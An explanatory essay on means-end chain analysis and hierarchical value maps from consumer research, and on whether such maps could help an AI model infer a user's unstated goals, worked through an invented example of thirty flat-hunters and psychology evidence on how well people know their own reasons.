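# Can hierarchical means-end value maps let AI infer unstated goals from stated ones?

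## Means-end maps and the problem of unstated goals

Means-end chain analysis is a family of interviewing and mapping methods that consumer researchers use to find out why people want the products they choose. An interviewer asks a person which features of a product matter, why each one matters, and then why that answer matters, until the person has nothing to add. The researcher combines many people's answers into one diagram, with lines connecting product features at the bottom to personal values at the top. Marketing researchers developed the approach in the 1980s. *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited* (Kilwinger and van Dam, 2021) lists later uses in tourism, project management and agriculture, where researchers have asked farmers why they do or don't adopt a new practice.

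A diagram like this looks useful for an AI assistant, meaning a language-model system that carries out a user's requests. Such an assistant often gets an instruction without the reason behind it. Suppose a user asks for a flat near the office and does not say why. She might want more time with her family, time to study, better health or more money left at the end of the month. All of these reasons fit the request, but the best flat is different for each.

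| Her reason | How a flat near the office would help | What she would want from the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Family time | A short commute gets her home before the children's bedtime | A second bedroom, a nursery close by |
| Study | A short commute frees her evenings for a course | A quiet room with space for a desk |
| Health | She can walk to work every day | A pleasant walking route, perhaps half an hour long |
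| Money | She can give up the car or the season ticket | Low rent, wherever it is |

In the health and money rows, an assistant that takes the request literally could recommend the wrong flat. If she wants the exercise, a flat half an hour's walk away is better than one across the road. If she wants to save money, and the extra rent near the office exceeds the fares she would avoid, the best flat is not near the office. An assistant that knew her reason could point this out. But a map records other people's reasons, and it is far from clear that those are enough to work out hers.

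### The terms

An attribute is a feature of a product or option, such as the flat being near the office. A consequence is what a person expects the attribute to do for them, such as give them a short commute. A terminal value is an end the person wants for its own sake, such as family life or health. Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar (2006), in *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory*, describe a finer version that splits each level in two, for example separating functional consequences like comfort or convenience from psychological ones like status. They also point out that consequences can be unwelcome, as for a student who dislikes the long hours of study but accepts them for a sense of achievement. The end therefore also matters to an assistant because it affects what the user will put up with. For example, a parent who wants to be home by six may accept a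 small kitchen.

The finer version also follows the social psychologist Milton Rokeach in dividing values into terminal and instrumental. The *Rokeach Values Survey*, a worksheet based on his lists, has eighteen of each kind. The terminal values include family security, health, wisdom, a sense of accomplishment and a comfortable life, so the list covers all four of the flat-hunter's possible reasons. The instrumental values are adjectives for ways of behaving, such as independent, responsible, ambitious and self-controlled. If the user wanted to live near work so she could stop relying on her partner for lifts, "independent" would be the instrumental value behind her request.

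"Instrumental" is a confusing word to borrow, because most writing on AI goals uses it to mean "wanted as a means to something else". An AI system that seeks money or computing power to finish its task has an instrumental goal. Living near the office is also instrumental in this sense, but it isn't an instrumental value in Rokeach's sense because it isn't a way of behaving.

Rokeach's division between terminal and instrumental values may not matter much in practice. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz looked for it in survey data from 97 samples in 44 countries and found no sign of it in how people's ratings of values grouped together. He also cites a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated sixteen values phrased both ways, as a noun and as an adjective, with virtually the same results. Rokeach's lists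 also overlap, since "independent" is an instrumental value and the worksheet explains the terminal value "freedom" as "independence and free choice". As Schwartz notes, Rokeach accepted that a person can treat one terminal value as a means to another. The flat-hunter, for example, might want to stay healthy so that she can look after her children. Which goals she wants for their own sake depends on her, so a list of values can't settle it.

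A ladder is one person's chain of answers, from an attribute up through consequences towards a value. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) gives the example of a man who likes a wine cooler, a bottled low-alcohol drink, when he gets home from work. When the interviewer asked why a satisfying drink mattered to him, he could only answer that he enjoyed it. The interviewer then asked what he would drink if he had no coolers. He said he would probably drink light beer, but he found it hard to stop drinking beer. He would fall asleep early and miss talking to his wife once the children were in bed. His ladder runs from the drink's taste and low alcohol, through drinking less and staying awake, to a good family life, which would be hard to guess from his purchases alone.

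A hierarchical value map is a diagram that researchers draw from many people's ladders, keeping only the links that enough people mentioned. Reynolds and Gutman use "ladder" for what one person said and "chain" for a path on the pooled map. The distinction matters because a chain can appear on the map even if no respondent gave the whole of it. If some tenants link a nearby flat to a short commute, others link a short commute to free evenings, and others link free evenings to family life, the map will show a path from the nearby flat to family life that none of them described.

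### Where the method came from

Laddering began in clinical psychology. George Kelly's personal construct theory (1955) holds that people make sense of their world through pairs of opposites, which he called constructs, and that these form a hierarchy. To identify a person's constructs, Kelly showed them three things and asked how two were alike and different from the third. Marketing researchers still open interviews this way, as Reynolds and Gutman did with sets of three wine coolers.

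The "why" questions came from Kelly's doctoral student Dennis Hinkle. According to *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, Hinkle told Kelly that he had never made clear what a personal construct was, and Kelly suggested that Hinkle work it out. In his 1965 thesis, Hinkle drew ten constructs from each participant by having them compare themselves with two people they knew. He asked which side of each construct they would prefer to be described by, and why. The answers gave him ten more abstract constructs. For each pair of constructs, he then asked whether a change on one would be likely to cause a change on the other. According to *Laddering*, in the same encyclopaedia, Bannister and Mair named the "why" procedure "laddering" in 1968, and a ladder usually ends in a statement of the person's values.

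Rokeach published his two kinds of value in 1973, and in 1982 Jonathan Gutman put the pieces together in the means-end model, in which people choose products as means to valued states such as happiness or security. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues set out the four assumptions he made:

- Values play a dominant part in directing choice.
- People sort products into classes according to the values those products might satisfy.
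- All actions have consequences.
- People learn which consequences go with which actions.

An assistant that infers goals from requests would rely on the same assumptions. The last one is a reason for caution, because if people learn these links from experience, people with different experience will have different links.

Reynolds and Gutman wrote their 1988 article partly because marketers had begun to use "laddering" for any in-depth interview. The article became the standard account of the method, but more than thirty years later Kilwinger and van Dam found that researchers still had no standardised way of analysing the data.

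Hinkle was studying how individuals see themselves, and he asked each participant directly how one construct bore on another. Marketers later wanted to describe a whole market and were willing to lose detail about individuals. The hierarchical value map is the marketers' tool, but an assistant with one user and one request has a problem much closer to Hinkle's.

### Upward, downward and sideways

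Means-end maps began with products, but a goal can take the place of the product. *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures* (Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen, 1995) puts a focal goal in the middle of a hierarchy. Asking "why?" leads to the goals above it, and asking "how?" leads to the means below. In the paper's example, the focal goal is losing weight, the goals above it are a long and healthy life and feeling good about oneself, and the means below it are lighter meals, no snacks and regular sport. The paper also draws on psychological work suggesting that people mostly think about their actions at a middle level, where they can pursue them most efficiently. This may be why the user asks for a flat near the office, since "family life" would be too abstract to search for and a list of acceptable streets would be too detailed to bother with.

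Upward inference goes from a means to its end. For example, if someone wants to live near the office, she probably wants family time. But one means can serve many ends. Reynolds and Gutman include a made-up data set of 67 ladders about wine coolers. Of the ladders that reach a value, seventeen start from price, and of these, seven end in accomplishment, five in self-esteem and five in belonging. Guessing "accomplishment" each time would be wrong in ten of the seventeen cases. All seven ladders that start from crispness end in belonging, so guessing "belonging" for those would always be right. Because the data are invented, they aren't evidence about real drinkers, but they illustrate that an upward inference is less reliable when the ends above a means are more widely spread. Living near the office seems much closer to price than to crispness in this respect, since it could serve many different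 ends.

Downward inference goes from an end to other means. If the user mentions that she wants more time with her children, the assistant can look for flats near a nursery even though she never asked for one. Psychologists also have an interview for this direction, which Bannister and Mair called "laddering down" and Landfield, in 1971, called pyramiding. When the end is unstated, the assistant has to infer it first, going up from the office to family life and then down to the nursery. A wrong guess about the end then undermines every choice of means based on it.

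Sideways inference, or value-to-value inference, takes one value a person holds as evidence that she probably holds another. The best-known basis for this is Schwartz's circle of ten types of value, in which neighboring types share a motivation and opposite types conflict. Benevolence, which is concern for the people one is close to, sits next to conformity because both involve behaving in ways that one's close group approves of. It conflicts with achievement because pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others. The two broadest oppositions on the circle appeared in 96 and 94 of Schwartz's 97 samples. Individual values were less consistent. "Healthy" was among a handful whose meaning seemed to differ between samples, so an assistant can infer rather little from a flat-hunter's mention of her health.

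Schwartz's circle is based on correlations between people's ratings, which are a different kind of evidence from ladders. Moving sideways from one value to another on a hierarchical value map requires going down to a means they share and then up again. This is less reliable than it looks, because free evenings might lead to family life for half the tenants on a map and to study for the other half, with no tenant wanting both.

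A goal can be missing from a means-end map for several reasons. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who both say that using less pesticide saves money, while only one group adds that it is better for their health. The other group may care less about health, or may not know that pesticides harm it. If they are organic growers, they may never consider pesticide levels at all. The map looks the same in each case. A flat-hunter who doesn't mention her health could be in any of these positions, and they call for different responses. She might be glad to hear about a benefit she didn't know of, but irritated to hear about one she doesn't want.

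All of this assumes that the map is good. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, so a second round of interviews with similar tenants would reproduce a reliable map of flat-hunting. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement forecasts something else, such as which flat a tenant goes on to rent. A map could easily be reliable without having predictive validity. Interviewers might collect the same respectable reasons from tenants year after year and learn nothing about where any of them will live, if tenants come up with those reasons on the spot because someone kept asking why. Researchers disagree about how much this happens.

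## How a hierarchical value map is made

Most researchers who draw these maps still follow the procedure Reynolds and Gutman set out in 1988. They find out which attributes each respondent notices, ask why each one matters, sort everyone's answers into shared categories, count how often one category leads to another, drop the rare links and draw the rest. Respondents take part only in the first two steps, and several of the researcher's choices in the later steps determine whose reasons appear on the map.

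Researchers still use this interview. In the plan for *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), interviewers start from a working habit, such as using or not using AI to review AI-generated code, and keep asking why until they reach a value such as professional integrity.

### Finding the attributes

Interviewers usually give people options to compare rather than asking directly which features matter. Kilwinger and van Dam studied how 31 Ugandan farmers chose a supplier of banana plants. They wrote nine possible sources on cards, including a laboratory, a nursery, a neighbour and the farmer's own land, and showed each farmer nine sets of three cards. For each set, the farmer said which two sources were more alike and in what way. This produced a list of opposites, such as near and far. The farmer then chose the preferred side of each pair, which became the bottom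 of a ladder.

The answers depend on which options the cards show. Farmers described a large-scale farmer as far away compared with a neighbour, but as close by compared with a nursery. A preference for "close" also doesn't mean that closer is always better. Both points apply to the flat-hunter. If the other flats she has seen are an hour away by train, "near the office" might easily include one half an hour's walk away.

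Ranking is an alternative to sorting. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, had twenty Dutch students list ten organisations they might work for and rank them. The interviewer asked why the first was better than the second, the second better than the third, and so on. Every attribute elicited this way has influenced a preference between two real options, whereas a person sorting three cards may name differences that don't affect their preferences.

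Sometimes people need a specific occasion in mind to make a useful comparison. When Reynolds, Gutman and a co-author asked people to compare fast-food restaurants, they got answers like "hamburgers versus chicken", which weren't useful. They got better answers after asking when people went to such places and with whom, and then repeating the question for that occasion, such as a mother shopping with her children at lunchtime.

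Reynolds and Gutman report that people can typically name ten or twelve differences within a product category. The interviewer then chooses which to pursue, using prior knowledge of the subject or the respondent's ratings of their importance. This selection may leave out some of a person's reasons before the interviewer asks "why".

### The "why" interview

Van Rekom and Wierenga reproduce a ladder from Reynolds and Gutman's earlier research on airlines:

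aircraft type → more space → physical comfort → get more done → accomplishment → self-esteem

The passenger started with an attribute, the type of aircraft. More space, physical comfort and getting more done are consequences, and accomplishment and self-esteem are values. It matters a lot where the questions stop, because someone who stopped at physical comfort might offer this passenger a reclining seat and a film when he wants somewhere to work.

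Much of an interviewer's skill lies in helping people who get stuck. Reynolds and Gutman say that some people get stuck because they have never thought about the answer, and others because the question feels too personal. For the first group, they suggest asking about a particular recent occasion or about the opposite choice. In one of their sample interviews, a man says he buys 12-ounce bottles of wine cooler out of habit. Asked why he doesn't buy the 16-ounce size, he says it gets warm before he can finish it, so he throws some away, which makes him angry because he is in charge of the family budget. His ladder ends in responsibility to his family.

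Some of the other techniques look riskier. When a respondent can't explain why he drinks coolers at a friend's house, the interviewer asks why his friends serve them. He guesses that they want to impress people, and that this is "probably related to their self-esteem". Reynolds and Gutman put self-esteem at the top of the resulting ladder, assuming that his guess about his friends was really about himself. They also mention that, on sensitive subjects, the interviewer can put the respondent at ease by revealing a personal fact, "typically fabricated", though they call this the most dangerous option.

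An interviewer can also draw out an answer by staying silent. One respondent says carbonation has no benefit and he has no particular reason for liking it. The interviewer waits. "Come to think of it," he says, it makes the drink crisp and refreshing. After a few more questions, he describes the drink as a reward for finishing a chore, with accomplishment as the value. Reynolds and Gutman treat answers like this as discoveries about motives the person hadn't put into words. But he could equally have made his up to fill the silence, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

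CGIAR's *User guide to means-end chain analysis*, written for an international network of agricultural research centres, is stricter and allows interviewers to ask only "which one do you prefer" and "why is this important to you?" This gives them fewer chances to suggest an answer, but presumably also leaves more ladders unfinished.

Even with the full set of techniques, Reynolds and Gutman's typical 60- to 75-minute interview produces few ladders. About three-quarters of respondents give two or three, and the rest can't give more than one.

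### Soft and hard laddering

The procedure described so far is soft laddering, a free conversation in which people answer in their own words and in any order. If someone gives two reasons for the same thing, the interviewer can follow both, and the ladder branches. For example, someone looking for a flat might say that a short commute gives her more time at home and makes her less tired, and the interviewer would ask why each matters.

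Hard laddering makes the person complete one ladder at a time, with each answer more abstract than the last. It often needs no interviewer. Pieters and colleagues, studying why people want to lose weight, gave 51 marketing students a sheet with four rows of three boxes joined by arrows. Students wrote a reason for losing weight in the first box of a row, why that reason mattered in the second, and why that mattered in the third. They could leave boxes blank, and on average they filled in 2.9 rows with 2.3 goals in each. The form limits each ladder to three goals, so the airline passenger's ladder, which has five steps above the aircraft type, wouldn't have fitted.

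Hard laddering appeals mainly because it allows larger samples. *The Elderly Perceived Meanings and Values of Virtual Reality Leisure Activities* puts the minimum for a soft study at twenty people and the typical size of a hard study, run by telephone, e-mail or questionnaire, at more than fifty. CGIAR recommends about forty interviews for soft laddering. *Motivations and Barriers for Sheep and Goat Meat Consumption in Europe* used hard laddering partly because free conversations would be difficult to run in the same way across the several cultures it covered.

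Researchers still mostly prefer to interview people. Borgardt (2020), in *Means-End Chain Theory*, reviewed 157 articles from 2001 to 2018 and found soft laddering alone in about 52% of them, hard laddering alone in 19%, both in 16%, and no stated method in the remaining 13%. Borgardt describes hard laddering as less biased, since no interviewer steers the answers. CGIAR objects that it captures fewer of people's own categories. That seems a more serious problem than interviewer bias when the aim is to find unstated goals, because a form is likely to miss an unusual reason.

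### The association pattern technique

The association pattern technique does away with open answers altogether. Ter Hofstede and colleagues (1998), in *An Investigation into the Association Pattern Technique as a Quantitative Approach*, developed it so that researchers could collect means-end data from large samples. Each respondent gets two ready-made tables. One pairs attributes with consequences, the other pairs consequences with values, and the respondent ticks every pair that she thinks belongs together. A flat-hunter might fill them in like this:

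| | Short commute | Low travel cost | More time at home | Less stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near the office** | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| **Has a home office** | | | ✓ | |

| | Family | Achievement | Health | Financial security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short commute** | | | | |
| **Low travel cost** | | | | ✓ |
| **More time at home** | ✓ | | | |
| **Less stress** | | | ✓ | |

She has ticked some things she might never have mentioned in conversation. She agrees that less stress is good for health and that a home office would give her more time at home, but she may not be looking for either. Her blanks are a little more informative than silence in an interview, because the option was in front of her.

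The tables also have no box for a link between two consequences. In an interview, she could say that a short commute gives her more time at home. In the table, she has to tick "more time at home" directly against "near the office", which doesn't show that the short commute connects the two.

Researchers also have to write the row and column headings. Van Rekom and Wierenga used a related survey that listed the same eleven items as both rows and columns. They chose the items that students had most often named as ends in the twenty interviews, then mailed the questionnaire to a thousand other students. The survey therefore left out goals that came up too rarely in those interviews.

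### Coding the answers

In open interviews, hardly any two people use the same words, so the researcher codes the ladders by putting answers with the same meaning under one label. In Kilwinger and van Dam's example, "will generate a higher yield" and "will increase the production" both become "increase yield". The researcher also decides whether each label is an attribute, a consequence or a value.

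Researchers have to judge how broad to make the labels. Reynolds and Gutman grouped "not too tired", "not too drunk", "don't say dumb things" and "don't get numb" under "avoids the negatives of alcohol", partly because none of the four would have enough links to appear on the map as a separate label. But the combined label hides the difference between someone worried about embarrassing himself and someone worried about falling asleep.

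Kilwinger and van Dam separate coding from what they call condensing, which groups opposites under a broader heading. Some farmers in their study wanted improved banana varieties and others wanted traditional ones. Grouping both under "cultivar type" shows that the variety matters to farmers but not which one they want. A label like "distance from the office" would likewise hide whether flat-hunters want to live close to work or, as some might, as far away as they can.

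Usually two or more people code the ladders separately and then settle their differences. Pieters and colleagues, who used three coders and twelve categories, also applied rules to tidy the ladders. If a student gave two answers in a row from the same category, they counted them as one. If a student went from one goal to a second and then back to the first, they deleted the return, which loses the student's statement that the second goal also served the first.

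### Thirty flat-hunters

An invented example makes the counting easier to follow. Suppose an interviewer talks to thirty people who are looking for a flat, and each gives one ladder. After coding, the ladders are:

| People | Ladder |
|---|---|
| 6 | near the office → short commute → more time at home → family |
| 4 | near the office → short commute → more time at home → achievement |
| 6 | near the office → short commute → less stress → health |
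| 4 | near the office → low travel cost → financial security |
| 1 | home office → more time at home → family |
| 9 | home office → more time at home → achievement |

So twenty people want to live near the office and ten want a flat with a home office. (Achievement here might mean finishing a degree or getting a business going in the extra hours.)

The implication matrix shows how often each element leads to each other element. A direct link joins two adjacent elements on a ladder, as when someone says that being near the office means a short commute. An indirect link joins two elements on the same ladder that have at least one other element between them, such as "near the office" and "family". In the matrix below, plain numbers count direct links and numbers in parentheses count indirect ones. Rows are means and columns are ends.

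| | Short commute | Low travel cost | More time at home | Less stress | Family | Achievement | Health | Financial security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Near the office** | 16 | 4 | (10) | (6) | (6) | (4) | (6) | (4) |
| **Home office** | | | 10 | | (1) | (9) | | |
| **Short commute** | | | 10 | 6 | (6) | (4) | (6) | |
| **Low travel cost** | | | | | | | | 4 |
| **More time at home** | | | | | 7 | 13 | | |
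| **Less stress** | | | | | | | 6 | |

The full matrix would have ten rows and ten columns, but parts of it are empty because no links lead to attributes or from values. The 7 under "family" counts six people who started from the office and one who started from the home office. The direct links total 76.

Real matrices are larger and sparser. Reynolds and Gutman say that they usually have 30 to 50 elements, and that often only half of the non-empty cells have at least three mentions.

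### Choosing a cut-off

A map showing every link in a real matrix would be unreadable, so the researcher sets a cut-off level, the minimum number of mentions a link needs to appear. With a cut-off of 5, the thirty-person map loses the links from "near the office" to "low travel cost" and from "low travel cost" to "financial security", because each has only four mentions. This removes the whole travel-cost chain, and with it the goal of four people. An assistant that looked up "near the office" on this map would find no sign that anybody wants to be near the office to save money.

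Researchers often judge a map by the share of all links that it keeps. The example shows how little that share says about whose goals are missing:

| Cut-off | Different links drawn | Share of the 76 direct links kept | Values missing from the map | People whose value is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 100% | none | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 89% | financial security | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 74% | financial security, health | 10 |
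| 8 | 4 | 64% | financial security, health, family | 17 |

By published standards, 74% is respectable. Reynolds and Gutman say that a cut-off of 4, with 50 respondents and 125 ladders, will typically account for as much as two-thirds of the relations. Pieters and colleagues also chose 4 for their weight-loss map. They counted only direct links and kept 72% of them using 13% of the cells in the matrix, which is a good trade-off for a readable diagram. Their map still includes all twelve goals, so a map can leave out that many links without losing any goals. In the flat example, though, the map keeps a slightly higher share of links but leaves out the goals of a third of the people.

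There is no agreed way to choose the cut-off. Reynolds and Gutman advise trying several, usually from 3 to 5 for a sample of 50 or 60, and keeping the most informative and stable map. Pieters and colleagues suggest plotting the share of links kept against the cut-off and looking for a bend in the curve, or finding the point where a small number of cells accounts for most of the links. All of these rules are meant to produce a good summary of the group.

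*Understanding the role of scientific evidence in consumer evaluation*, a study of natural remedies for osteoarthritis, states the assumption that justifies dropping rare links: those that very few people mention are either idiosyncratic or play a minor role in the decision. This is reasonable for a company writing one advertisement, but a reason that is rare in the sample can still be the only one that matters to the person who has it. The four people who want to save on travel, for example, didn't mention family or health. If the user is one of them, a map with a cut-off of 5 leaves out the reason the assistant needs.

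The plan for the software-professionals study is for interviewees to rank their own chains by relevance, which would provide some of the information that counting leaves out.

### Counting mentions or counting people

In the flat example, everyone gives one ladder, so 16 mentions of a link come from 16 people. Most real respondents give several ladders, so one person can mention the same link more than once. Suppose each of the four people who want to save on travel adds a second ladder: on a bus route → low travel cost → financial security. The link from low travel cost to financial security now has eight mentions from four people.

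With a cut-off of 5, the link from low travel cost to financial security is still left off the map when counting people, but it appears when counting mentions. "Near the office" and "on a bus route" each lead to low travel cost only four times, so neither of those links appears, and low travel cost has nothing beneath it on the map. Counting mentions is especially likely to favor values and the consequences just below them, because ladders that start from different attributes often meet higher up.

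Reynolds and Gutman present both methods as options. They see a case for counting every mention, since an element's importance depends partly on how many connections it has, but they concede that this distorts the map. Among software programs, Kilwinger and van Dam found that Laddermap counts people, LadderUX counts mentions and MECAnalyst lets the user choose. MECAnalyst's manual normally recommends counting each link once per respondent so that talkative respondents don't dominate. Kilwinger and van Dam add that most papers don't report which method they used. The Kenyan study *Maize variety traits for different needs* reports counting people, using the spreadsheet that Foolen-Torgerson and Kilwinger (2023) published as *MECAnalysisTool*.

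Counting people rather than mentions seems the better default for an assistant, since it needs to know how many people had a reason, not how often they repeated it. The number of times one person mentions a reason might indicate how much they care about it, but a total pooled across people doesn't separate repeated mentions from the number of people who gave the reason.

### Drawing the map

Reynolds and Gutman draw the map by working through the matrix row by row. With a cut-off of 5 and direct links only, the flat example starts at "near the office", where the first number that is high enough is 16, for "short commute". The "short commute" row leads to "more time at home" (10), and that row leads to "family" (7), which completes one chain. A second pass over the same rows adds "achievement" above "more time at home" (13) and a branch from "short commute" through "less stress" to "health"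 (6 on both links). The "home office" row then adds a link to "more time at home" (10).

The finished map has "near the office" at the bottom left and "home office" at the bottom right. A line rises from "near the office" to "short commute", where it splits. One branch goes to "less stress" and then to "health". The other goes to "more time at home", where the line from "home office" joins it. From there, one line goes up to "family" and a thicker one to "achievement". None of the lines cross, which Reynolds and Gutman say a researcher should try to ensure "at all costs".

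Indirect links don't get lines of their own, but they affect which lines appear. In Reynolds and Gutman's invented wine-cooler data, two people link a fancy label directly to "more feminine", and two more link them through quality. Only the combined count reaches the cut-off of 4, so the map has a single line from the label to "more feminine" and leaves out the step in between. The map can also omit a direct link because a longer path covers it. Four people link carbonation directly to quenching thirst, but the map shows only the route through "refreshing".

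Indirect links are also a check on whether anyone holds a whole chain from bottom to top. On the flat map, the indirect count for "home office" and "family" is only 1, even though the path between them through "more time at home" has 10 on its lower link and 7 on its upper one. Reynolds and Gutman's own map shows a path from crispness to self-esteem, although no ladder in the data contains both. The paths from crispness and carbonation share their middle steps, so on the map each seems to lead wherever the other does. Reynolds and Gutman point this out and call it an artifact of the way the map is built. Someone who had only the finished diagram could not detect it.

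The height of each element usually follows from its label as an attribute, consequence or value. Pieters and colleagues had only goals, so they calculated the height instead. They divided the number of links in which a goal was the end by the total number of links that included it. A goal scores near 0 if people want it mostly for the sake of other things, and near 1 if they want it mostly for its own sake. Getting slimmer scored 0.08, self-esteem 0.53 and happiness 0.89. In the flat example, the attributes score 0, the values score 1 and every consequence scores one half, because no ladder starts or ends at a consequence. The formula therefore doesn't show that a short commute comes before time at home.

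A different coder could have produced a different map from the same thirty interviews. "More time at home" covers both people who want to see their children and people who want to get some work done. Suppose the coder had split it into "time with family" and "time to work", and everyone's answer had matched the value at the top of their ladder. With the same cut-off of 5, the map would keep the link from "short commute" to "time with family" (a count of 6) but drop the one to "time to work" (4). "Home office" would lead only to "time to work" (9). The fork above "more time at home" would be replaced by two separate routes, one from the office to family and one from the home office to achievement.

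## Three answers to whether a map can reveal unstated goals

Suppose good interviews and coding have made the map of the thirty flat-hunters as good as such maps get, and a thirty-first person asks an assistant for a flat near the office. Whether the map helps the assistant infer this person's unstated goals depends on what the thirty were doing when they answered "why is that important to you?"

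On the goal view, people who explained why they wanted a flat near the office were reporting the goals that guided their search, so a stated means points to its end. On the sceptical view, they were voicing associations, or composing a reason because somebody asked. On the no-map view, it hardly matters what they were doing, because a language model already knows the common reasons for wanting such a flat and can ask the user which one applies. Consumer researchers and psychologists developed the first two views to explain shoppers and experimental subjects, so applying either to an assistant takes extra steps.

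### Ladders as records of goals

The goal view rests on Gutman's means-end model, in which people learn what products do for them and choose the ones that serve their values. If Gutman was right, the value made the consequence matter, the consequence made the attribute matter, and the attribute settled the choice. A ladder follows these steps in reverse, so an interviewer who starts with the attribute and keeps asking why should arrive at the value.

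In an example that Reynolds and Gutman take from a study of salty snacks, one woman gave this ladder:

flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

The ladder shows that she likes strongly flavoured chips because she eats fewer of them. Someone who knew only that she likes them might mistakenly offer her a bigger bag.

The links matter as well as the goals. Olson and Reynolds argued in 1983 that the links carry the meaning a product has for someone, and Pieters and colleagues point out that two people can have the same four goals but connect them differently. In their weight-loss study, the connections between students' goals gave information about how involved the students were with losing weight that the goals alone did not. Involvement means how personally relevant the subject feels, so this result is about motivation, not whether anybody dieted.

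Pieters and colleagues also tie the model to two theories from outside marketing. One, from Carver and Scheier (1981), describes people as steering their behaviour by goals at three levels. The lowest is a program, a familiar routine such as buying a present for one's spouse. Next is a principle, such as being considerate, and the highest is a system concept, such as one's idea of the relationship or of the person one would like to be. The higher levels regulate the lower ones. A husband who buys a present his wife will hate has completed the program without being considerate. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it found a flat near the current office for someone who wants to be home for bedtime, even though she had said the office is moving across town in the spring.

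Vallacher and Wegner (1985) start from the fact that one action can be described in many ways. Eating, for example, is both chewing and swallowing and getting nutrition. At any moment, one description is uppermost in a person's mind and guides what she does. Which one depends on the context, the difficulty of the action and her experience with it. This can explain how a goal goes unstated without being hidden. The flat-hunter may think of what she is doing as "finding somewhere near work" and not have family life in mind, even though it is a real goal of hers one level up.

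Some early evidence fitted this picture. Bagozzi and Dabholkar (1994), in *Consumer Recycling Goals and their Effect on Decisions to Recycle*, collected ladders from 133 consumers reached by random-digit dialling and found that concrete goals led to more abstract ones. But attitudes and past behaviour came between the goals and the intention to recycle, so even a real goal may not lead directly to action.

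None of these researchers were trying to work out what a particular customer wanted. An assistant would have to do that from a single request instead of an hour's interview, and it would have to use other people's ladders to interpret the request.

A defender of the goal view can reply that the assistant only needs to be better informed than it was, not certain. Among the twenty invented flat-hunters who wanted to be near the office, guessing "family" from the request alone would be right for six. If the user adds that she wants more time at home, the same guess would be right for six of the ten people who said that. If she instead complains that commuting wears her out, the assistant could guess "health", which is where all six people who mentioned stress ended. So a user's passing remarks could help a lot, because each one places her higher on the map.

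The weak point is the interview. Carver, Scheier, Vallacher and Wegner give good reasons to think that people have hierarchies of goals, but that doesn't mean asking someone "why?" five times will reveal them. Reynolds and Gutman admit that on sensitive subjects people often give superficial reasons to avoid thinking about the real ones. They believe a skilled interviewer can get below these "surface reasons and rationalizations" to more fundamental ones. Sceptics agree that people rationalize, but doubt that repeated questioning gets past it.

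### Ladders as associations, or as talk

In a 1995 paper on laddering, Grunert and Grunert distinguished two readings of a means-end chain. On the motivational reading, a chain shows why people buy something. On the cognitive-structure reading, it shows which ideas a person has linked in memory, and those ideas may or may not influence her choices. Borgardt writes in *Conventional and Extended Versions of Means-End-Chain Theory* that the cognitive reading is currently dominant.

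People can know a means-end chain without being motivated by it. For example, a tenant with no children knows that a short commute gets parents home before their children's bedtime, but that has nothing to do with why she is looking for a flat.

Van Rekom and Wierenga describe memory of this kind as a network in which each idea gets its meaning from its links with others, with no necessary top or bottom. Laddering would make such a network look like a hierarchy anyway. The interviewer only ever asks "why", which pushes the answers towards the abstract, and the respondent never gets the chance to say that two things each lead to the other. (Their own data on the direction of links favour the network.)

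Bagozzi and Dabholkar (2000), in *Discursive psychology*, moved further from the goal view, despite their own recycling study six years before. Discursive psychologists study talk as something people do to justify themselves, persuade others or save face, without assuming that it reports an underlying mental state. Bagozzi and Dabholkar proposed this as an alternative foundation for means-end theory. They asked a national random sample of 603 people where they stood on President Clinton and why, and summarised the reasons in what they called declarative maps.

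A declared reason may not have caused the opinion. A voter could have disliked Clinton first and found the reasons when the interviewer asked for them. But a declared reason might still affect attitudes and behaviour, and Bagozzi and Dabholkar used their maps to test for such effects. Someone who has told an interviewer that she wants more time with her children may feel some obligation to act accordingly.

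On the discursive account, the map would show an assistant which reasons people give a stranger for wanting a flat near the office. It is easier to tell a stranger "I want to be home for my children" than "I want my boss to see me at my desk at seven", so the second reason could be common among tenants but rare on the map.

### How well people know their own reasons

People might know their reasons and still give an interviewer different ones. The evidence that they often don't know their reasons comes from psychology experiments unrelated to laddering. The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* notes that social scientists routinely ask people why they chose a detergent, took a job or moved to a new home, and questions whether the answers are worth having.

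In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance".

Another of their experiments comes closer to laddering, because people gave personal reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting these words to make "Tide" a more likely answer. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, that they liked the box, or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the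 word pairs, though nearly all of them could remember nearly all the pairs. An interviewer could easily have built a ladder from "my mother uses Tide" up to family.

When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that they had probably had an effect. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio for each target word:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ estimated number whom the cue had influenced

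The denominator is the number of students who gave the target word after seeing the cue, minus the number who gave it without the cue. If people knew what had influenced them, the ratio would be close to 100%. It ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody noticed a real influence, and for others far more people reported an influence than had probably experienced one.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people don't observe the causes of their choices. They apply a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, and they are right when the theory happens to be right. In one test, 152 students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some in a version without the description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. But 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact, and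 the students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so reading it gave students no advantage in judging its effect.

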